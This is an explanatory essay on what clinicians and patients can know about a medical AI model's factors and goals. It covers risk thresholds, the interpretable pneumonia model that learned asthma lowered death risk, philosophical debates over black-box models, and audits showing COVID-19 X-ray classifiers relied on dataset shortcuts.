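# What clinicians and patients can know about a medical AI's factors and goals

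## What counts as knowing an AI's factors and goals

Machine-learning models are used in a growing number of medical decisions. Some estimate a patient's risk of dying or of having cancer; others read scans, rank treatments or answer patients' questions. A doctor who gets a number or recommendation from a model usually knows little about how the model produced it, and the patient knows less. People disagree about how much doctors and patients need to know.

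The dispute is about knowing a model's factors and knowing its goal. Its *factors* are the facts about the patient that it uses and how much each one affects its output. Its *goal* is what people built and installed it to achieve, including the outcome they chose to predict and the mistakes they were willing to accept. A doctor can know a model's factors well without knowing its goal.

*Accuracy and Interpretability* (Funer, 2022) describes Alex J. London's view that medicine can manage without much insight of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for years without knowing how they worked, and London thinks a model of proven accuracy should be treated the same way. Funer agrees for much of diagnosis, but asks for more insight when a decision depends on what the patient wants from treatment.

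### How a model learns from patient records

A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. In supervised learning, the most common form, the examples are labelled pairs, as Zerilli explains in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. Each pair matches an input, such as a past patient's age, blood pressure and blood tests, with the outcome recorded for that patient. The outcome that developers choose to pair with the inputs is called the *target*.

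Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights on the inputs. The computer calculates a risk for every past patient, compares it with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. Nobody has to explain why a blood test should matter, and the final weights reflect associations in old records, which may or may not be causal.

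Developers then check the model on patients it did not learn from. If those patients come from other places or times, the check is called *external validation*. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that such a check should measure. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually expressed as the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

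### A risk score small enough to read

Suppose a hospital uses the following invented score for death within 30 days of admission:

log-odds of death = −3.0 + 0.04 × (age − 60) + 1.0 if blood pressure is low + 0.8 if blood urea is high

The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With log-odds, the factors' contributions can be added together. A patient of 75 with low blood pressure and normal urea scores −3.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = −1.4, which means odds of about 0.25 to 1, or a risk of about 20%.

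That one line contains everything there is to know about the factors. Low blood pressure multiplies the odds of death by 2.7, high urea by 2.2, and an extra fifteen years of age by 1.8. A doctor who knows that this patient's blood pressure has always been low and means little can subtract the 1.0 for low blood pressure, which reduces the risk to about 8%. She can also see what the score leaves out, such as the patient's other illnesses.

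The line explains the *whole model*, since it applies to every patient. An explanation of a *single result* applies to one patient, and here it would be that age added 0.6, low blood pressure added 1.0 and urea added nothing. With a score this simple, anyone can work out the second explanation from the first. That isn't possible with a large neural network, because the effect of one factor may depend on the values of hundreds of others, and an explanation that holds for one patient may fail for the next.

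### Four places where people set the goal

None of this tells the doctor whether to act on 20%. That depends on the goal, and people set the goal in four places.

Developers set part of a medical AI's goal when they choose its target, the outcome it learns to predict. "Death within 30 days" and "death in hospital" sound similar, but a patient who goes home and dies within 30 days counts as a survivor under the hospital target. A model trained on those records would rate such patients as safer than a model trained on 30-day deaths would.

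Another part is the *objective*, the quantity that training pushes up or down. For a risk model, this is normally a measure of error. Some models learn by trial and feedback instead of from labelled pairs. For these, the developers write a *reward*, a number that training maximises.

The *threshold* is the predicted risk above which the system raises an alert or recommends action. It follows from how bad each kind of mistake is. If a patient's risk is p, an alert is a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the patient alone has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed case. The alert is the cheaper option once p passes

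threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

For the patient of 75, counting a false alarm as 1:

| | A miss is nine times as bad | A miss is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% | 25% |
| Patient's risk | 20% | 20% |
| Expected cost of an alert | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of no alert | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Result | Alert | No alert |

The factors and the risk are the same in both columns. Only the goal differs, and that changes the advice. A doctor could not tell from the score alone which column her hospital was using.

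*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden et al., 2019) gives a fuller version of the formula, which counts the extra harm of missing a case compared with catching it. The paper applies the formula to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. It measures harm as the rough percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness, which is 95% after a missed cancer, 15% after a detected one and 5% after an unneeded operation. The extra harm of missing a cancer is therefore 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold, the model catches 98% of the cancers in the paper's data and correctly clears 61% of the benign tumours. The threshold that minimises the number of errors is 31%, at which the model catches 88% and clears 85%. This threshold treats a missed cancer and an unneeded operation as equally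 bad, even though it looks neutral.

Reasonable people choose very different thresholds. According to Van Calster and colleagues, discussions of ADNEX with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each cancer treated, while one who uses 40% accepts at most three for every two cancers treated.

The formula also needs a calibrated model, and real models are only partly calibrated. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, includes a search for the threshold that minimizes the weighted total of misses and false alarms. The best threshold was 0.48 when both errors had equal weight, 0.34 when a miss counted twice as much and 0.14 when it counted five times as much, where the formula gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. When a miss counted ten times as much, the search gave 0.02 and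 the formula gives 0.09, perhaps because the model's lowest probabilities were inaccurate.

Different groups choose the threshold in different settings. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes developers who show a clinical team the number of alerts and the share of cases caught at several thresholds, then let the team choose. In cancer referral, researchers often tune their algorithms to a national threshold of 3%. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* criticises this practice because investigations for different cancers differ in cost and harm. A 3% threshold implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral, whatever the cancer.

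The last place is the *purpose of whoever deploys the model*. When a model predicts a 20% risk of death, one hospital may call a senior doctor and another may start a conversation about palliative care. The purpose also affects the threshold. Wynants and colleagues point out that the threshold should be higher for surgery than for a scan, and that false alarms do more harm when waiting lists are long, because they delay patients who need the appointment.

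These places affect one another. Suppose the developers of the invented score had counted every death nine times during training. The constant would rise from −3.0 to about −0.8, the other weights would stay the same, and the 75-year-old patient's predicted risk would be 69% instead of 20%. A threshold of 50% on the new scale would give the same alerts as 10% on the old one. A doctor who learned only that the threshold was 50% would wrongly conclude that the hospital minded false alarms as much as missed deaths.

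Newer models can also make the target harder to identify. *SurvivEHR* describes a model trained on general-practice records to predict the time to the next recorded event, whatever it is. *Clin-JEPA* describes a system, ETHOS with its risk component ARES, that simulates many continuations of a patient's record and reports what share contain a given event. Such a system can be trained without settling on one clinical outcome. Someone chooses the outcome later, at the point of use, and may not think of this as setting a goal.

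All this is relevant to London's position. A high AUC does not determine where to set the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC of 0.91 unchanged, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. They add that no AUC value shows that a model is useful. London could answer that trials should test whether patients do better with the model than without it. That is a stronger answer, but someone still has to choose a goal by deciding what "better" means in the trial.

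### Complexity, secrecy and lack of training

A *black-box model* is a model that gets from input to output in a way people cannot follow. A *glass-box model* is simple enough that a person can see how each factor changes the output. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes three causes of opacity: companies keep algorithms secret, lay people lack the training to read them, and some algorithms are too complex for anyone to understand.

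Two of these can apply to the invented score. If a company sold it but kept the weights secret, the hospital would have a black box, even though the calculation is school arithmetic. If the company published the weights, a patient who didn't know what a logarithm is still wouldn't understand the score. Disclosure rules can address secrecy and teaching can address lack of training, but neither addresses complexity.

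Complexity comes in degrees. Zerilli calls a system "fathomable" if a person can hold all of it in mind, and "intelligible" if a person can inspect it piece by piece, as with a very long list of rules. Deep neural networks are neither, although every calculation in them is available in principle. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, instead distinguish inference opacity from training opacity. Inference opacity means experts cannot tell why a given input leads to a given output, because the network has far more weights than anyone can keep in short-term memory. Training opacity means they cannot tell how the data produced those weights; even the order in which the computer processes the examples can change the result.

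*Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* traces a chain from what developers understand, to what they tell physicians, to what physicians tell patients. Developers cannot pass on more than they understand, so gaps in their understanding also limit what physicians and patients are told.

An AI's complexity is much less of an obstacle to knowing its goals than to knowing its factors. Even the largest network's target, reward and threshold fit on a page, because people wrote them. When a doctor cannot find them out, it is usually because the company kept them confidential or nobody thought to write them down for her. But the network may compute something that matches the goal people set only most of the time. A doctor who knows the goal therefore knows what the builders aimed at, but only testing can show her how close they came.

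### Zerilli's case for reasons and aims

Even if no one can follow a network's mechanism, people may still be able to judge whether its decisions are justified. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and wants, the sort people give for each other's actions, is often enough for this. For example, a council that bans tall buildings would explain its decision better by stating that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban will do so than by documenting the vote with scans of its members' brains.

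Zerilli borrows the framework from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the "intentional stance" towards a thing means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and seeing whether that makes it easier to predict. This works well for a chess computer. If we assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, we can rule out most of its possible moves. In a predictive network, the facts about the case and the generalisations learned in training function like beliefs, and the prediction task functions like a desire. Zerilli means this as an analogy of function and does not claim that networks have minds.

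An explanation of this kind has to meet two conditions. It must be short enough for the person receiving it to understand, and it must predict, much better than chance, what the system would do with other inputs. Meeting the second condition shows that the cited reasons actually influenced the decision. An explanation that meets both does not prove the decision right, but it gives someone who knows the field what they need to judge it. One example from outside medicine is a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. If it turned out to link a man's Hispanic heritage, and a sibling's conviction for picketing, with high criminality, that would be enough to challenge his score without inspecting the network.

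For the 75-year-old patient, such an explanation might be that the alert fired because she is old and has low blood pressure, and because the hospital wants to miss very few deaths. A doctor can test this explanation by predicting that a 45-year-old man with normal results won't trigger an alert, and can reject it if low blood pressure is normal for the woman.

Zerilli supports the argument by comparing networks with human brains, which he says are just as hard to follow. He argues that a machine that takes over a human job should face the standards that applied to the human. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, an earlier paper he co-wrote, similarly objects that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Hatherley and colleagues use the same comparison to defend post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a black-box model has given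 its output.

The comparison omits the commitment that comes with giving a reason. A surgeon who declines to operate because a patient is too frail will usually try to stay consistent with that reason, since colleagues will want to know why if she operates on a frailer patient the next day. A network is under no such pressure to stay consistent with a reason attached to its output. Zerilli's predictive condition partly makes up for this, but only if someone checks whether the stated reasons continue to hold.

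Zerilli also names cases where reasons and aims are not enough. An explanation may fail to predict the system reliably. The system may be very simple, like the invented score, so that a full account is readily available and people rightly expect it. Malfunctions require engineers who understand the system's internals. The hardest case for medicine is a counterintuitive correlation. Sometimes a third fact explains it. When none does, a doctor may know exactly which factor the model used and still not know what to make of it, and he thinks it would be rash to dismiss the finding merely for being strange.

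His argument is weakest on goals. He concedes that the desires of a prediction model are "somewhat trivial", since all it does is assign a score, and he notes that it has no ulterior motives, unlike a parole officer with undisclosed ties to a prisoner. That seems right about the supervised predictors he has in mind. But people decided what happened to the alert above by weighing a missed death against a false alarm, and their aims were far from trivial. An explanation in terms of reasons and aims has to include their aims too.

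### What the clinician needs and what the patient needs

*Clinical trust* is a clinician's readiness to act on a model's output without working out the answer themselves. It is well placed when it rises and falls with the model's actual reliability. In *Black box medicine and transparency*, Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020) warn against pursuing trust for its own sake. They recommend aiming for a trustworthy system and giving people the information to decide intelligently whether to trust it. They also observe that disclosure can completely fail to communicate if nobody considers who will read it.

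*Informed consent* is a patient's voluntary agreement to a test or treatment after learning and understanding what matters to the choice. The law has more than one standard for what information matters.

Clinicians and patients want to know different things about a model. According to Ordish and colleagues, health professionals want to know which features the model generally relies on, so they can compare them with clinical judgement, and which features counted for the patient at hand, so they can act on the result and explain it. Patients want to interpret the result for themselves and decide about their own care. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue that in shared decision making, where clinician and patient choose together, the clinician is responsible for ensuring that a recommendation fits the medical evidence, and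 the patient for judging whether it fits her values.

Like clinicians, patients may need to know about an AI's factors, not only its goal. Muralidharan and colleagues describe the case of Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live, and wants to live until her granddaughter is born in six months. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by their quality) recommends palliative care, while her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy. Alice can see that the algorithm's goal differs from hers, but she cannot tell whether to ignore its recommendation. It may recommend palliative care because chemotherapy would cause suffering that she would not accept either, or because even chemotherapy would not keep her alive for six months. To find out, she needs to know something about the factors and the outcomes they point to, in terms of what she cares about.

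For other decisions, the model needs to supply only a risk estimate. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If a well-calibrated model estimates his risk, he can apply his own threshold instead of the hospital's. For this reason, Wynants and colleagues recommend giving the risk as a number, without a threshold, wherever there is time to discuss it, as with couples who want to know their chance of a pregnancy. In emergency medicine there is seldom time, so clinicians use the threshold the hospital chose beforehand.

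## A pneumonia risk model whose reasoning could be read

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Their models predicted each patient's probability of dying. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and is safer for people who aren't very ill.

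*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which neural networks were the most accurate pneumonia risk models. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which produces additive scores like the invented one for the 75-year-old patient. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. They did so because a less accurate but readable program had learned from one of the data sets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

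### Why a true pattern was dangerous

The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The data had no factor for intensive care, so its effect appeared in the models as an effect of asthma.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, 25% would die at home, and the hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%. The model predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients, which is accurate only if they get intensive care. Because 5% is below the cutoff, the hospital sends them home, where their risk is 25%.

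Ordinary testing would not have exposed this problem. The patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so a model with the asthma rule would predict their deaths better than a model without it. External validation would not expose it either if the other hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care.

The researchers knew they could correct how the networks treated asthma by dropping the asthma factor, retraining without asthma patients, or relabeling those patients as deaths. They rejected the networks because they did not know what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside a network. The researchers inferred it was there because the rule-learning program had found it. Logistic regression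 had learned the rule too, but they could correct that model by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

### Reading and editing a curve

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the data sets with a glass-box model called a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It has this form:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

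Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The function g converts that probability to log-odds, and b0 is a baseline. Each f_j is a curve that shows how much one factor, x_j, raises or lowers the log-odds. Each f_jk does the same for a pair of factors and can be displayed as a heat map. Without the pairs, the formula is an ordinary generalized additive model, or GAM. If every curve is also a straight line, it is logistic regression.

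Training builds the curves from many small decision trees. Caruana and colleagues repeated this on 100 resampled versions of the data and averaged the results, which also gave them rough error bars. The method then searches for pairs of factors that account for the errors left by the single-factor curves. The final model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs among the data's 46 factors.

A clinician can read the age curve directly. It is flat at about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Going from 45 to 86 adds 0.62 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9, leaving aside the pairs that include age. On the temperature curve, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log-odds, enough to raise a patient's risk from 10% to 23%.

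The asthma "curve" has only two positions, for patients with and without asthma, and the model placed the first below zero. A clinician who knows why can delete the term or redraw it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that asthma contributes −0.5, that everything else about a patient comes to −2.0, and that the hospital admits patients above 10%:

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk | Decision |
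|---|---|---|---|
| As learned (−0.5) | −2.5 | 8% | Send home |
| Deleted (0) | −2.0 | 12% | Admit |
| Redrawn (+0.5) | −1.5 | 18% | Admit |

Clinicians have to judge how high to redraw the asthma term, because the records mostly cover asthma patients who got intensive care. Deleting the term is easier to defend, but the model would then ignore asthma and still underestimate the risk for an asthma patient about to go home.

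Caruana and colleagues warn that deleting asthma from the data and retraining could also go wrong, because the curves for correlated factors would change, and wheezing or chronic lung disease might take over part of asthma's effect on the predicted risk. In their model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain already lowered that risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommended investigating before editing the model. The 1990s study had missed both patterns. Finding them is probably the paper's best evidence for a readable model, since the asthma problem was already known.

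### Accuracy against black-box rivals

The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of them and tested on the other 4,352. They also tried a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For that they had 3,956 factors, trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012, and tested on 100,823 from 2013. The black-box rivals were random forests, which average many decision trees, and LogitBoost, which adds up many small models that each correct the ones before. The AUCs were:

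| Model | Type | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Glass box | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Glass box | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Glass box | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | Black box | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | Black box | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M had the highest AUC on pneumonia and nearly tied for the highest on readmission. Part of its lead over logistic regression came from learning the shape of its curves from the data. When the researchers instead gave it age bands and other ranges that medical experts had defined for the earlier study, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

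The comparison doesn't include neural networks, though, which the 1990s researchers had given up. On this data set, those networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, while the GA2M beat it by 0.014, so the networks may still have been slightly ahead. On the other pneumonia data set, the networks' lead over logistic regression had been 0.09, and Caruana and colleagues report no GA2M result there. The scores also come from 2015 methods and, for pneumonia, 1990s records. They show that a readable model could compete with strong black boxes of its time, but they don't show how such models compare with the large networks that developers now train on patient records.

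### What the curves leave out

A curve shows how much a factor matters to the model but not why. People who knew how hospitals worked had to identify intensive care as the explanation for the asthma curve. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may occur because retirement changes people's insurance or access to care, and the second because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but they also say the second could be an artefact.

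Some of the model's curves reflected what staff did rather than the patient's condition. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no blood urea result, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. Staff had coded heart rate as zero for 91% of patients, meaning it was normal or not measured, and the data contained no rate between 40 and 120. If a doctor entered a true heart rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve that wasn't based on any patients.

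The curves also cannot show what the target leaves out. A patient who survives after weeks in intensive care counts the same as one who recovers at home in days. More seriously, the model was trained to predict death after whatever care the patient received, but its purpose was to help decide who needed care. A clinician who studied all 56 terms would have to infer that mismatch from a curve that looked wrong.

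The error about asthma was easy to catch because the model's curve showed asthma lowering a patient's risk. If good care had only halved the apparent danger of some other illness, that illness's curve would still have pointed upwards and looked reasonable, and a clinician would probably have accepted it. People who read a model catch the errors that contradict what they already know.

Size also limits how readable a model is. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to check, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them by their contribution to each patient's risk. One patient's predicted risk of 93% came mainly from repeated hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. Another's came largely from six drugs, mostly for cancer and the side effects of treating it, which together multiplied the odds of readmission by about 4.7. A sorted list may help a clinician judge one result.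 But people found the asthma problem by looking at what a model had learned in general, which gets harder with every added term.

### Aspirin, lithium and the asthma rule

Caruana (2017) later argued in a talk that a model is unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it, even with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95.

London draws nearly the opposite lesson. He would judge medical AI by whether it works, as doctors judged aspirin and lithium. He argues that medicine knows little about causes and that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. He concludes that testing deserves more weight than explanation, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because choosing a less accurate model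 that is easier to understand means more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

London also has an answer to the asthma case, which Blackman and Veerapen (2025) present alongside the usual account in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. He argues that the asthma rule is a bias only if the model is supposed to predict risk independently of current care. If the goal is to predict who will die under standard care, the rule is correct. He adds that with fuller data on treatments, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

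He is right that the fault lay in a target that didn't fit the model's purpose. Opacity did not cause it, since the readable models learned the same rule. But his remedy may not have been available. A model can learn what happens to asthma patients without intensive care only from asthma patients who went without it, and the hospitals may have had very few such patients.

The researchers noticed the problem because they read one of the model's rules. Even without a readable model, a careful designer might have asked at the start whether records of treated patients could support decisions about withholding treatment. A trial in which the model chose who went home could also have exposed the problem, but that would have meant sending asthma patients home.

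The comparison with lithium has another weakness, raised in one of the replies that Blackman and Veerapen quote. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she knows why she is prescribing it to this patient, and she can hold back if the patient is much older than the people in the trials. She doesn't know the reasons for a black-box recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen respond that she can still compare her patient with the patients in the training data. That is a sensible precaution, but it would not have helped with the pneumonia model. The training data included asthma patients but no record of how hospitals had treated them.

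### Whether reliability is enough for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general account of how a doctor can be justified in trusting a result that nobody can trace. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a model's result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can support this:

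- checks of the model against known solutions and real data;
- robustness analysis, which asks whether results reflect the problem itself or quirks of the model;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts.

They accept transparency as a further indicator but think it isn't enough on its own. To make a black box transparent, developers normally add a second algorithm that describes the first, and then someone has to show that the second can be trusted. This objection applies to added explanations but has little force against the pneumonia model, because the model's curves are the calculation that produces its prediction.

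The asthma rule is a hard test for their four indicators. It would have passed a check against real data, for the reason already given. It would probably have looked robust, since the rule-learning program, logistic regression and later the GA2M all found it. There was no history of use to consult. The fourth indicator, expert judgement, did catch the problem, but only because the experts could read the rule. Reliabilism can account for the case if experts may inspect what a model has learned, but it then depends partly on the insight it was meant to replace.

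Durán and Jongsma think doctors can all trust a reliable algorithm and still disagree about what to do. They imagine one that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The two groups weigh overtreatment against a missed infection differently, and both could say they were putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that they find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear. They also discuss the gap between justified belief and justified action.

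Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that the four indicators are too vague to use. They set no minimum for accuracy or robustness, and the formal definition compares a reliable process only with an unreliable one. If the previous model was poor, a slightly better one might qualify.

His objection to London is more practical. A model's performance can collapse in another hospital in the same city if staff label data differently or use other cameras, whereas researchers often assume that a drug that works in a well-designed trial will work in similar patients elsewhere. Grote cites a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. London could accept this and ask for trials in more places, but he would still have to say how many are enough. A good average result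 would also not show that the model is right about the next patient.

### What doctors do with an accurate model

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) make the main reply to London that a prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it well. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is more common among experts, after the algorithm has made a visible mistake, and when users find the algorithm opaque.

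Suppose doctors alone get 80 of 100 cases right, a black-box model gets 90 and a glass-box model gets 87. If doctors follow the black box half the time and the glass box nine times in ten, whether or not the advice is right, they will get 85 cases right with the black box and about 86 with the glass box. Doctors would therefore do slightly better with the less accurate model, but they would do better with the black box if the gap in accuracy were large enough or if they were less reluctant to follow it.

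The argument shows that this can happen but not how often. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits and object only to preferring accuracy in every case. They also argue that developers have reason to build readable models even if doctors prefer them out of prejudice, because an unused model helps nobody. That may be good advice for developers, though training doctors to rely on proven tools would also address the prejudice. It is also not always good for clinicians to follow a model readily. Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones and can be misled by the inaccurate ones.

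Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, defend readable models on other grounds. Biases in the data may stay hidden if nobody can see what a model has learned. Finding errors on a computer is also far cheaper than finding them in the kind of trial a new drug needs. The pneumonia study is a good example, because researchers caught the asthma rule before any patient depended on it.

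They also argue that readability affects who is to blame. In their example, a model mistakes COVID-19 for a cold and a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. A doctor who fully understood the model's faulty reasoning and still followed it seems more responsible than one who could not see the reasoning. This seems right, but it also means a developer could give a busy doctor 56 curves and then hold her responsible for any fault she missed. Yoon and colleagues see a similar shift of responsibility in a 2016 US law that exempts some decision-support software from the testing required of medical devices if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

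### Whether simple models can do the job

All this matters less if readable models are as accurate as opaque ones. Hatherley and colleagues report the view of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and critic of post hoc explanation, that simple models can often match deep networks when the data consist of naturally meaningful facts. The pneumonia data were of this kind, since each of the 46 factors meant something to a doctor, unlike a single pixel of a scan.

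Grote doubts that the result carries over to every task. He thinks a regression or decision tree is unlikely to match a deep network where the network performs exceptionally well. He has more hope for deep networks with readable parts. One such network assesses breast lesions on mammograms by comparing them with typical examples, and it was trained on lesions whose edges radiologists had marked. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that it is unclear how it compares with an unconstrained network. He still favours models designed to be readable, because he prefers stable performance that people understand to brilliant performance with occasional bad failures. He admits that this is partly a value judgement and that new black boxes could change this trade-off.

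Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring a model to be readable must limit performance in principle. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can equal the best model overall but never beat it. This is mathematically correct, but developers choose among the models they can train on limited data, and there a more flexible method can do worse, as random forests did against the GA2M. Which model is best also depends on the task. Deleting the asthma term makes the pneumonia model worse at predicting the recorded deaths but safer for deciding whom to send home.

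### Whether a doctor's oversight is enough

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers, published over six years, on whether medical AI must be explainable, and found no consensus and no trend over time. One camp follows London, and the other follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who would add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

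They conclude that the arguments count against black boxes that decide alone, but not against those that advise a clinician. They point out that doctors already work with diagnoses that have no known cause, and that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. A doctor can weigh a model's output against everything else she knows about the patient, as she does with a guideline.

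This is harder to do with a single number. Suppose an emergency doctor who knows that asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous sees a predicted risk of 8% for a patient with asthma. If the model has already added something for asthma, she should leave the figure alone, because correcting it would count asthma twice. If the model has subtracted 0.5, as in the invented example, the figure should be at least 12% and perhaps 18%. A black box would show her 8% in both cases. To use her own knowledge, she needs to know what the model did with asthma, though she doesn't need to follow the whole model.

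## Image classifiers and the explanations added to them

The pneumonia model's factors had names, so a doctor could at least ask how it used asthma. She can't ask that kind of question about a model that classifies images, because its inputs are pixels, and a pixel in the same position may show a mole in one photograph and a shirt in the next. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters a network as 150,528 numbers, and listing them all would not tell her why the model classified a mole as malignant.

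The factors that matter are patterns of pixels that the network learns during training. Its early layers usually respond to edges and colours, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. Nobody chose or named the patterns, so researchers use post hoc explanations to find out what they are. They must then check whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it names the factors that determined the output. Alex DeGrave, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, led two audits that did this, one of chest X-ray models and one of skin-lesion classifiers.

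### Chest X-ray models that learned where an image came from

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, were suspicious of the data because many groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the film, would then separate the two classes as well as the disease did. A model that relies on such a cue has learned a *shortcut*, a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the illness.

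They trained networks of the same kind on two datasets. One copied the published studies, with 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. The other had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from one region of Spain, which should have been a fairer comparison. Each network was then scored on unseen images from its own dataset and on images from the other. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the AUCs:

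| Training data | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Journal figures and US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second about 60%. Nine other network designs, including some that other groups had built for COVID-19, did no better. A logistic regression had the same problem, so complexity was not the cause either.

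The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Differences in how visible the disease was could otherwise have explained the gap. Journals tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the Spanish "positives" may have had normal-looking lungs.

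### Heat maps, and a test of what they suggested

A *heat map*, also known as a saliency map, colours each part of an image by its influence on the output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients. The software starts from a comparison image, in this case an X-ray without COVID-19, and turns it into the patient's X-ray in small steps. At each step it calculates how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. It averages these sensitivities, multiplies the average by the difference between the two images at that pixel, and repeats the process with many comparison images. In symbols, the score of pixel i is

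φ_i(x) = average over x′ and α of [(x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

where x is the patient's image, x′ a comparison image and f the model's output, while α runs from 0 at the comparison image to 1 at the patient's.

Some of the heat maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Others highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, arrows that journals had added, or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. In one positive X-ray, the strongest colours were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

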